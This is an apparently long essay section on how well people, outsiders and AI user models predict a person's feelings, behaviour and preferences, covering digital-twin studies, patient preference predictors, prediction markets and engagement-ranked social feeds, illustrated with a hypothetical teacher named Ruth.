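Eight men and 33 women took part, and 25 of the women made forecasts. The stranger's rating roughly halved the error in those forecasts, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had a similar result. Participants in both experiments still expected information about the event to be the better guide, and three-quarters of the women in the dating study still thought so afterwards.

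Another possible explanation for the dating result is that women enjoyed the date more after reading that someone else had enjoyed one with the same man. Every woman had read the rating before she met him, so it could have shifted everyone's enjoyment towards it, but only those who saw it before forecasting could have allowed for this. The same researchers later replicated the results with a Korean sample, according to a second project summary on Grantome. They also found that people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, although the two were equally useful.

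The result matters here because recommender systems also predict one person's reaction from other people's. To see when this works, suppose, with invented numbers, that men's average enjoyment ratings from women differ by about 20 points, and that one woman's rating of a given man typically differs from his average by about 10 points.

- If she predicts an average date every time, her typical error will be √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points.
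- If she copies one stranger's rating, it will be √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, because the stranger's personal taste adds to the error as well as her own.
- If she copies the average of 100 strangers' ratings, it will be about 10 points. More strangers won't reduce it further, because what remains is due to her own taste.

If we swap the two numbers, so that women disagree by 20 points about men who differ by only 10, a woman who copies one stranger will be off by about 28 points and would do better to predict an average date. Gilbert agrees that another person's experience is a poor guide where reactions vary widely, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*. Collaborative filtering tries to avoid this problem by relying on similar users.

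This would help Ruth more if former teachers largely agreed about working in sales. If most of them disliked it for the same reasons, such as the quarterly targets, she should take their reports very seriously. If half loved it and half hated it, she would learn little from any one of them. She would also need reports of how they felt, which a log of clicks doesn't contain.

### Predicting one's behaviour

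Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who expect to behave better than their peers are wrong about themselves or about their peers. About a month before Cornell University's annual charity daffodil sale, the researchers asked some 250 students whether they would buy a daffodil. According to Dunning's account, reprinted in Sanidopoulos (2010), *Science Behind Holier Than Thou*, over 80 per cent said they would, but they expected only about half of the other students to do so. In fact 43 per cent bought one, so the students had predicted their peers' behaviour fairly accurately but greatly overestimated their own likelihood of buying.

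Dunning's group has since repeated the comparison for charitable donations, cooperation and voting. In The Psychologist, the group reports that people consistently claim to be much more likely than their peers to do the decent thing.

The daffodil study compares overall rates, so it doesn't show that outsiders predict a person's behaviour better than she does. Suppose 83 of 100 students say they will buy a daffodil and 43 do, and that all 43 buyers are among the 83. Then 40 students were wrong about themselves. An outsider who knew that 43 would buy, but not which ones, would do best to predict that no student would, and would be wrong 43 times. Epley and Dunning similarly found in a 2006 follow-up that self-knowledge makes people's forecasts more biased but better at distinguishing those who will act from those who won't.

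An outsider who has a person's record might correct the bias without losing that advantage. The LessWrong post *Others' predictions of your performance* describes an experiment of this sort by Erik Helzer and David Dunning (2012), who asked Cornell students to predict their next exam grades. The post says peers' predictions are often better because people predicting their own performance give too much weight to their intentions and goals and too little to their past results. A colleague asked to bet on whether Ruth will leave teaching this year would think of all the Augusts when she said she would and didn't, while Ruth would think of how determined she feels.

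The daffodil study can't separate bad forecasters from students who meant to buy a flower and then walked past the stall.

### Knowing one's own character

Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* tested the common assumption that people know themselves better than anyone else does. It compared people's daily behaviour with their ratings of themselves and with other people's ratings of them. In a later project report, Vazire summarised this and related work as showing that people know themselves about as well as others know them.

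People know some of their traits much better than others, which the average does not show. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, predicted that people would be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe from outside, and that others would be better judges of traits on which everyone wants to score well. She tested 165 volunteers, who rated themselves and did several tasks that measured each trait objectively. According to Science 2.0's *Other People Know You Better*, people were the best judges of their own anxiety, friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and strangers could judge extraversion as well as anyone.

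Vanity doesn't fully explain why people misjudge their own intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of themselves had almost no relation to their test results, because some were much too high and others much too low. Their friends often rated them more highly than they rated themselves, but still gave the cleverest people the highest marks. But Vazire advises trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives.

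Other studies have found a similar division. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge* cites work by David Kolar and colleagues (1996) in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour in a laboratory, such as how assertive or talkative they would be, better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. According to the chapter, people understand their own emotional experience better than anyone else does. Ruth's friends may therefore be better judges of whether she is assertive enough to sell textbooks, while she may be the better judge of how anxious cold calls make her.

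### Reporting one's attitudes and values

Stockings and daffodils are poor tests of whether people know what matters to them. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire about moral principles, then used a trick with the paper to reverse some of the statements after people had answered. Many then argued for the opposite of the position they had marked. The experiment is open to the same objection as the others, since people who noticed the change may have gone along with it. Participants may also never have had to act on such abstract principles. Even so, the result makes it harder to say that choice blindness affects only trivial preferences.

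More recent evidence suggests that people know their own attitudes quite well. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 replications of an experiment on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's attitudes to social groups from how fast they sort words and pictures. In all 17, participants accurately predicted the pattern of their own results across five pairs of groups, although many psychologists had thought the test measures attitudes people don't know they have. The original author ran or closely supervised every replication, so independent teams still need to repeat the experiment.

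Liking one group more than another is different from valuing time with one's mother over money. To test people's reports that they hold a value like that, researchers would have to follow them for years and see whether they kept saying so and lived accordingly, which neither of these experiments did.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge the experiments test

The stocking and novel experiments test whether people know why they chose something, which isn't directly one of the five kinds of self-knowledge in the first section. The experiments are still relevant to what a person values, because someone who is wrong about why she wants a thing may keep wanting it for a reason that doesn't exist. Choice blindness experiments are more closely related to values because they test whether people stand by a preference, but most of the preferences were minor and seconds old. The Implicit Association Test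 replications concern attitudes, which are closer still to values, and people did well in them.

The academics and the speed daters mispredicted their future feelings, which gives Ruth a good reason to consult people who have made the same move. The daffodil and exam studies, like the work on assertiveness and talkativeness, are about future behaviour, where she should expect to be too optimistic. Vazire's finding about anxiety supports trusting people about what they feel now.

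None of these experiments tested whether people know their present circumstances, such as how often a sick parent needs them, or whether they know what is good for them overall. To test knowledge of overall good, the experimenters would have had to pick a theory of well-being.

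## How accurately AI user models predict people

Most published tests of user models put questions to people, have the model predict their answers, and count the matches. As with the ratings of Dawn, the person's answers are the standard, so these tests can show how closely a model matches them, but not that it is right where the person is wrong. Suppose an assistant predicts Ruth's answers to 100 questions about her work and matches 95 of them. The other five count as the assistant's mistakes, even if Ruth was wrong about herself in some of them, and a perfect score would mean only that the assistant gave the same answers she did.

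To show that a model is more accurate about Ruth than she is, researchers need an independent criterion, such as whether she has resigned a year later or how she then feels about having moved. They also need Ruth's own forecast, made at the same time as the model's, because a model that correctly predicts her resignation hasn't outperformed her if she predicted it too. Few studies test AI models against later behaviour, and tests that also include the person's own forecast seem to be rare.

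### Personality from Facebook likes

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published the best-known evidence that a computer can judge people better than their friends can. The researchers used the pages that tens of thousands of Facebook users had "liked" to predict their scores on a questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a later study that reused these predictions, describes the method as a LASSO regression, which weights the most predictive likes and ignores the rest. The researchers split the users into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted to the other nine.

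The model's scores correlated with people's ratings of themselves at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for their friends' ratings. Squaring 0.56 shows that the model's scores and the self-ratings shared about 31 per cent of their variation. With about 300 likes, the model also did better than the average spouse. An earlier study by Kosinski and others found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.43 for the five traits, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*.

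Because accuracy was measured against self-ratings, a friend who correctly thought someone was lazier than she admitted would have scored worse than a model that reproduced her flattering opinion of herself. This could easily have happened, since Vazire found that friends judge some traits more accurately than people judge their own.

The researchers also used the personality scores to predict 13 other facts about participants. Scores based on likes predicted four of these better than scores based on self-ratings: activity on Facebook, number of friends there, field of study, and substance use. These facts are closer to an independent test of accuracy, but two of the four concern Facebook itself, which favours a model built from Facebook data. The study also compared only two sets of personality scores. It did not ask participants to predict their own substance use, which they already knew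 and had reported to the researchers.

### Digital twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made digital twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then took several surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, then had a language model read each interview and predict that person's survey answers. Two weeks later, participants took the surveys again, which showed how often people gave the same answers.

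In the first version of Park and colleagues' study, the twins matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, and people repeated about 81 per cent of their own answers when asked again. Dividing 0.69 by 0.81 gives the 85 per cent that others have quoted since. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is easily mistaken for a rate of raw agreement. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an accuracy of about 85 per cent that approaches people's own consistency, although Park and colleagues had already divided by that consistency to get that figure.

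Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The set of questions has changed slightly, so people's own consistency in this version is 79.5 per cent.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
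| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview, surveys and training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.95 |

Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would give a ratio of 0.75, which makes 0.87 less impressive. The gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points. Using the interview closed half of that gap, and using both the interview and surveys closed two-thirds. Decision trees trained on survey data, a much older technique, matched 72.6 per cent of answers, though they had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.

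Predictions based on demographic facts, which an outsider could collect without talking to anyone, were almost no better than guessing the most common answer. The improvement came from what people had said about themselves. During the interview, they directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave the model something to infer the answer from in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. The success of these twins seems poor evidence that people's accounts of themselves are unreliable, since the twins depend on those accounts.

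A twin could in principle predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose Ruth has a settled opinion on each of a set of yes-or-no questions, but through haste or mood she gives the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time. If she answers the questions twice, two weeks apart, her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. A twin that always gave her settled opinion would match 90 per cent of her answers on either occasion. This would be a reason to let the twin flag possible slips, but not to let it overrule her settled opinions, because its accuracy would come from reproducing them.

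### Digital twins on new questions

The most thorough critical test of digital twins, AI models that each simulate one person, came from a Columbia University group that includes Olivier Toubia. The group had already released *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a set of answers by over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. It had reported that twins built from these answers predicted people's responses 87 per cent as accurately as people matched their own earlier answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and gave each person's twin the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a particular job.

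Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, and a language model given no information about the person scored 0.734. So only about an eighth of the twins' advantage over random guessing came from personal information. A model given just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the twins with all 500 answers.

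The twins were better at telling people apart. Across participants, their answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic versions, though a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation. Peng and colleagues explain how a twin can improve on this measure without getting closer to the real answers, using the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. An assistant with this fault might correctly predict that Ruth minds long drives more than her colleague does but misjudge how much, which it would need to get right to weigh driving against salary.

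The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own. The twins did perfectly on factual questions that real people got wrong. They also showed some famous psychological effects in classic experiments but not in new versions that Peng and colleagues designed, which suggests that the models' training data included the classic ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) raises the same worry about its own results, and adds that people's answers are noisy, which limits how well any twin can match them.

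These findings look hard to square with Park's. On Park's newer simulations, twins with interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time, the reverse of what the Columbia group had found. Better language models may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results stayed modest. The questions probably matter more. Park's twins mostly predicted survey attitudes from interviews and surveys about related attitudes, while the Columbia twins had to predict reactions to things they had no information about. A decision like Ruth's resembles the second task more than the first. (Park and two of his co-authors have also founded a company that develops such simulations.)

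### Predicting what people do

Park's participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much of a sum to give to someone else. The games tested predictions against what people did rather than how they described themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody and 0.27 for demographic simulations. Two hours of interview and a long series of surveys therefore didn't make the predictions more accurate. People's choices were fairly consistent, differing by only 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, so there was a pattern to predict.

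Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect what they do when money is at stake. The daffodil buyers in the last section overestimated their own generosity, so a twin based on their predictions would be too generous. The twins in this study instead leaned towards whichever choice earned the most. Their error seems to come more from the language model's assumptions about rational behaviour than from people's self-flattery.

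Records of behaviour might be a better basis for predicting behaviour. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) tests whether a model can predict what someone will do next on a computer. In one example, a user alternated between a cricket match and the charts of a machine-learning project. One prediction, which scored 0.52, captured the alternation but not the exact clicks, and another attempt at the same sequence scored 0.72. These predictions cover only the next few minutes, and a habit is much easier to extrapolate over minutes than over a change of career.

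*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well language models could predict which comment a particular person would like next from fragments of that person's past activity in Luxembourgish. Off-the-shelf models were inaccurate and assigned high confidence to their mistakes. Training on the task made them more accurate and brought their confidence closer to their actual results, but most people use assistants without this training. A wrong prediction that someone will regret a decision does less harm when the assistant presents it as uncertain than when it presents it as 95 per cent certain.

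### Predicting patients' wishes

When a patient can no longer make decisions and left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative, called the surrogate, what the patient would have chosen. A model that predicts the patient's choice is therefore compared with the people closest to the patient. Mill claimed that each person cares most about their own good, and he thought people this close were the likeliest exceptions.

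Relatives and other surrogates correctly predict whether a patient would want treatment only about 68 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a 2006 review of 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, summarised in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Researchers described situations such as a coma after a stroke, asked patients whether they would want treatment, and separately asked surrogates to predict the answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't seem to help either, though *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists individual studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had discussed or heard the patient's wishes were more accurate.

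Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most Americans want, using no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates, who had known the patient for years, were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

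In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it as a statistical model that would estimate the wishes of a patient who can't be asked. The model would draw on large surveys recording people's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, and the treatments they would want in various situations. In 2024, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and records. They begin with a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

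*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working predictor based on machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in medical records, and a third used more information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, which is modest for a question with two answers, but all three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners.

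Nobody has shown that the fully personalised version works. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had not finished or formally tested a prototype, and *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no predictor of any kind has been successfully introduced into clinical practice. Some researchers have tested GPT-4 on simulated patients, including 50 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*. Simulated patients follow a statistical pattern derived from real ones, so a model can predict them by recovering that pattern. Real people are harder to predict because they may depart from it. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which also uses simulated patients, leaves open whether such models can predict individuals.

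Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's records show what she wanted, doctors can read them without a personalised predictor, and if they don't, the predictor will produce something plausible from what people in general want. This is persuasive where the patient once wrote plainly about life support, but it doesn't account for records that contain many weak hints, none of which would settle the matter for a human reader. Park's twins got much of their accuracy from such hints. But they interpreted the hints with general knowledge about people, as with the student who presumably had no supervisor, so Marchegiani could reply that they still relied on population patterns.

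All these studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what healthy, or at least competent, people say they would want. Earp and colleagues explain why little else is possible. Patients who can't decide can't confirm a prediction, some die without regaining the ability, and those who recover may have been changed by their illness. They suggest also studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. But people's wishes can change even without such an illness. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. If, to simplify, 30 of 100 people reversed a yes-or-no answer, a predictor that got all their first answers right would match only 70 of their later ones. A predictor that got 70 per cent of the first answers right would match 58 per cent of the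 later ones (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), if its mistakes were unrelated to the changes.

### Who gets the wrong predictions

A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes fall mainly on particular people. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everybody would be 75 per cent accurate, but it would be wrong about everyone in the other 25 per cent. Mill's complaint about general presumptions applies fully to those people, however accurate the rule is overall.

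People whose preferences differ from the majority's often have other things in common. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences in what people want. In an invented example, a hospital has 80 patients from a group in which 75 per cent would refuse treatment and 20 from a group in which 40 per cent would. A model that predicts refusal for everyone is right about 68 of the 100 patients, including 75 per cent of the first group but only 40 per cent of the second. If it instead predicts that everyone in the second group wants treatment, it is right about 60 per cent of them, but by treating them all as typical of their group, it is wrong about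 the eight who would refuse.

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits. Park and colleagues found that better information shrank some of these gaps. Accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education when the models had only demographic facts, and by 2.7 points when they had interviews and surveys. The gap for political ideology fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, but the gap for religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. People of different ideologies also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered the same questions twice, so some people are harder to predict because their answers change more.

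Ruth can't tell from an assistant's overall accuracy how accurate it is for teachers in their forties who care for a parent. People in unusual circumstances have the most reason to want advice suited to them, but they are also the most affected by a shortage of similar cases.

### A person's own forecast against an outsider's

The closest thing to a large contest in predicting people's own futures takes place without AI on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Users often ask about themselves, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. The price of a bet works as a probability. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the final prices on 6,150 of these questions, from 1,660 users, with what happened.

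The crowd on Manifold was too optimistic about whether people would do the things they had asked about, although earlier research, such as the Cornell exam study, suggested that it would be more realistic than the person. Its final prices implied that people would do these things 49.4 per cent of the time, but they did them 45.0 per cent of the time. For questions about elections, technology and other outside events, the prices were off by only 0.9 points. Bettors who had dealt with the person before did no better than strangers.

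Bets by the person in question accounted for 38 per cent of the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome, compared with only 9 per cent for people who asked about outside events. Chen and colleagues tried to correct the prices with a formula learned from earlier questions, but this improved the forecasts by just 1.5 per cent. The crowd mainly failed to tell which people would succeed, and a general adjustment for optimism doesn't help with that.

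This supports Hayek's point about knowledge of particular circumstances, but the comparison was uneven. In 95 per cent of cases the question opened at the default price of 50 per cent, so the person hadn't made a forecast at the start. People also control whether they go to the gym and usually report the result themselves, and some of their late bets may have been on things they had already done. The strangers typically knew little more than the question, whereas an assistant with three years of Ruth's messages would have much of the information they lacked.

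A proper test of such an assistant could follow, say, 1,000 teachers who are about to move into sales. Each would estimate her chance of resigning within a year and predict her satisfaction from 0 to 10. The model would make the same two forecasts from her records, without access to hers, and she wouldn't see its forecasts. A year later the researchers would check who had resigned and ask everyone how satisfied they were.

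They would need to score the forecasts carefully. A common method squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a resignation as 1 and staying as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose 30 of every 100 teachers resign. If all of them had put their chance of resigning at 10 per cent, their average score would be 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. If the model had said 40 per cent for everyone, it would score 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22. The model would score better without using any information about individual teachers, just because its forecast was less optimistic. Someone who looked up the resignation rate and said 30 per cent for everyone would beat both, with 0.21. The model would have to beat that simple forecast as well as Ruth's own to show that it could predict her in particular.

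Even this test covers only teachers who move into sales. No one can check a forecast of how a teacher who stayed would have felt in sales, and those who stay may differ from those who go. The researchers should also try combining the two forecasts, since Epley and Dunning found that a biased self-prediction can still be informative. If adding Ruth's forecast to the model's made it more accurate, she would know something relevant that wasn't in her records, even if the model's forecast alone was more accurate than hers.

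## Whether a predicted choice shows what is good for a person

Suppose Ruth's assistant did well in that test, and its forecasts for teachers moving into sales beat the teachers' own. It now correctly predicts that she will take the publisher's job if offered it. Anyone concluding from this that the job is good for her would have to reason as follows.

1. Ruth will choose the sales job over teaching.
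2. So she prefers the sales job.
3. So the sales job would make her life go better than teaching would.

The step from 1 to 2 treats Ruth's choice as a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what a person does. This step fails if she signs the contract in anger after a bad lesson. The step from 2 to 3 fails if she doesn't know that the publisher is nearly bankrupt, or if she expects to be miserable in sales and is taking the job only to pay for her mother's care. A more accurate forecast would not prevent either mistake, because the forecast was already correct.

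Recommender systems depend on the same two inferences when they count finishing a video in the video's favour. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks watching videos about an illness because a friend is having tests for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing videos about the illness. People finish videos because they enjoy them, because the videos frighten them, or because they want to check a claim, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons.

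### When longer sessions are worth less

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that somebody will take it away. The host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to argue that platforms would misjudge their users even if they cared only about making them happy.

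Their model splits a user into two parts. "System 1" acts on impulse, while "system 2" judges what a video is worth and looks ahead. After each video, the user may go straight to the next one on impulse. If not, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account the time it expects to lose to impulse. The model describes a feed with four numbers.

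- *v* is what a video is worth to the user while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next video, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, a user who opens the app then gets:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

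net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the videos Ruth wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The extra videos are worth nothing to her, so she loses *W* on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video she wants is worth 1.5 points to her and that the time she spends watching it would be worth 1 point elsewhere.

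| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Two of these changes lengthen her sessions from 10 videos to 14. One raises the value of a session from 5 points to 7, and the other cuts it from 5 to 1. A company that sees only how long she stayed can't tell which change it has made. With the last feed, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The company's records would show her watching more and more and then suddenly leaving.

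If moreishness is the only thing the company can change, the feed with the longest sessions is always worth nothing to her. In this example, that happens when *p* is about 0.83 and she watches 15 videos. Raising *p* up to that point lengthens her sessions, but raising it further would make her quit.

Moreishness can sometimes be good for Ruth, though, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in *p* also adds 0.04 points to the value of a video. Ruth then does best when *p* is 0.5, where she watches 11 videos and gains 6 points, one more than from the original feed. A company trying to maximise session length would raise *p* to about 0.9, where she would watch between 18 and 19 videos and gain nothing. Sessions can also grow without any impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

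Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to value if nothing in the feed is very moreish and everything in it is worth about the same. They suggest checking whether a feed is like this by asking some users how they feel about the session they have just finished. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, too few to rank every video but enough to check whether people are happier after longer sessions. In the model, once sessions reach a certain length, longer ones are worth more to the user if *q* is greater than *p*, and less if *p* is greater than *q*.

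The company in this model takes advantage of Ruth's impulses without meaning to, because it has mistaken longer sessions for happier users. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), Sunstein likes recommendation algorithms but worries about those that take advantage of people's biases or lack of information, and he wants a legal right not to be manipulated. A law that required proof of bad intent would not cover what the company does to Ruth. An assistant that worked only for her could make the same mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf would also favour whatever kept her watching, if it could learn only from her behaviour.

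Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that their model assumes system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Rizzo and Whitman would object that the dieter may have judged better when eating the tiramisu than when making the promise. A model can show that engagement and value might diverge, but not how often they do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap among 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said, for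 each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Their answers are stated preferences, meaning preferences people report when asked.

Participants preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological set by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the ranking chose were much angrier than the others (by 0.75 standard deviations), and the ranking also favoured tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the site.

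The audit therefore supports a gap for politics but not a large one in general. If the ranking mostly served people's impulses against their better judgement, they would probably have rejected its choices when asked about each one, and on the whole they didn't. People may also enjoy reading angry material more than they like to admit, just as the Cornell students were less generous than they expected to be. In that case the ranking might have correctly predicted what they enjoy, and their answers would describe what they wish they enjoyed.

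Milli and colleagues also tested what would happen if a feed followed stated preferences. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter had chosen. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Tweets by people on the other side also became rarer, so a feed based on stated preferences could leave people hearing less from those who disagree with them.

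The researchers partly remedied this by putting the less hostile tweet first when two tweets had the same score. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-break relies on the researchers' own view of what a good feed contains, but only where the user has expressed no preference.

These results have limits. The new ranking had only 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement-based system had picked about half of them. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered each feed at a single point in time. It also measured what people wanted to see, not whether seeing it did them any good. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, as an objective list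 theorist might say, someone who sincerely asked to hear only from her own side could be worse off if she got what she asked for.

Companies have their own evidence but rarely publish all of it. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports Instagram head Adam Mosseri's claim that users' satisfaction also drops sharply on a chronological feed. If that is true, engagement ranking does more than exploit impulses. But Mosseri made the claim while Australia was consulting on whether to force platforms to offer such a feed, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks.

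### Feeds that take requests

Platforms have begun to let people say what they want instead of inferring everything from their clicks. Instagram first tested a feature called Your Algorithm in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users edit a list of topics that the system has compiled from their activity. Mosseri said that as recommendations took over, the conversation between users and the system had become "one-sided". Instagram still doesn't let users request more posts from the accounts they follow, Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

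Other controls accept ordinary sentences. On Threads, a user can post a request that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the feed changes for three days, according to The Indian Express's *No more menu diving*. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced in October that Facebook users can also describe what they want in their own words, and that language models will help adjust their recommendations within the same session. Meta reports no figures on whether people are happier with the result.

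These requests don't replace the record of a user's behaviour. Meta combines what people write with what it has already inferred about them, so Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. In the earlier ranking example, a boastful video about leaving teaching scored 0.36 and a plainer one 0.20. Suppose Ruth asks for fewer boastful videos and the system takes 0.10 off the boastful video's score. At 0.26, it still ranks first, and if she watches it to the end, later videos like it may score higher.

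Trattner thinks an explicit pause should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, even if the user reads a related article in the meantime. After a softer request to "show less", the system could keep adapting to what the user does. Holding to the pause seems right when someone asks for it because she knows her own weakness. Ruth may ask for a month without such videos because she expects to click on them, much as the gambler leaves his bank card at home, and counting her clicks against her request would defeat its purpose.

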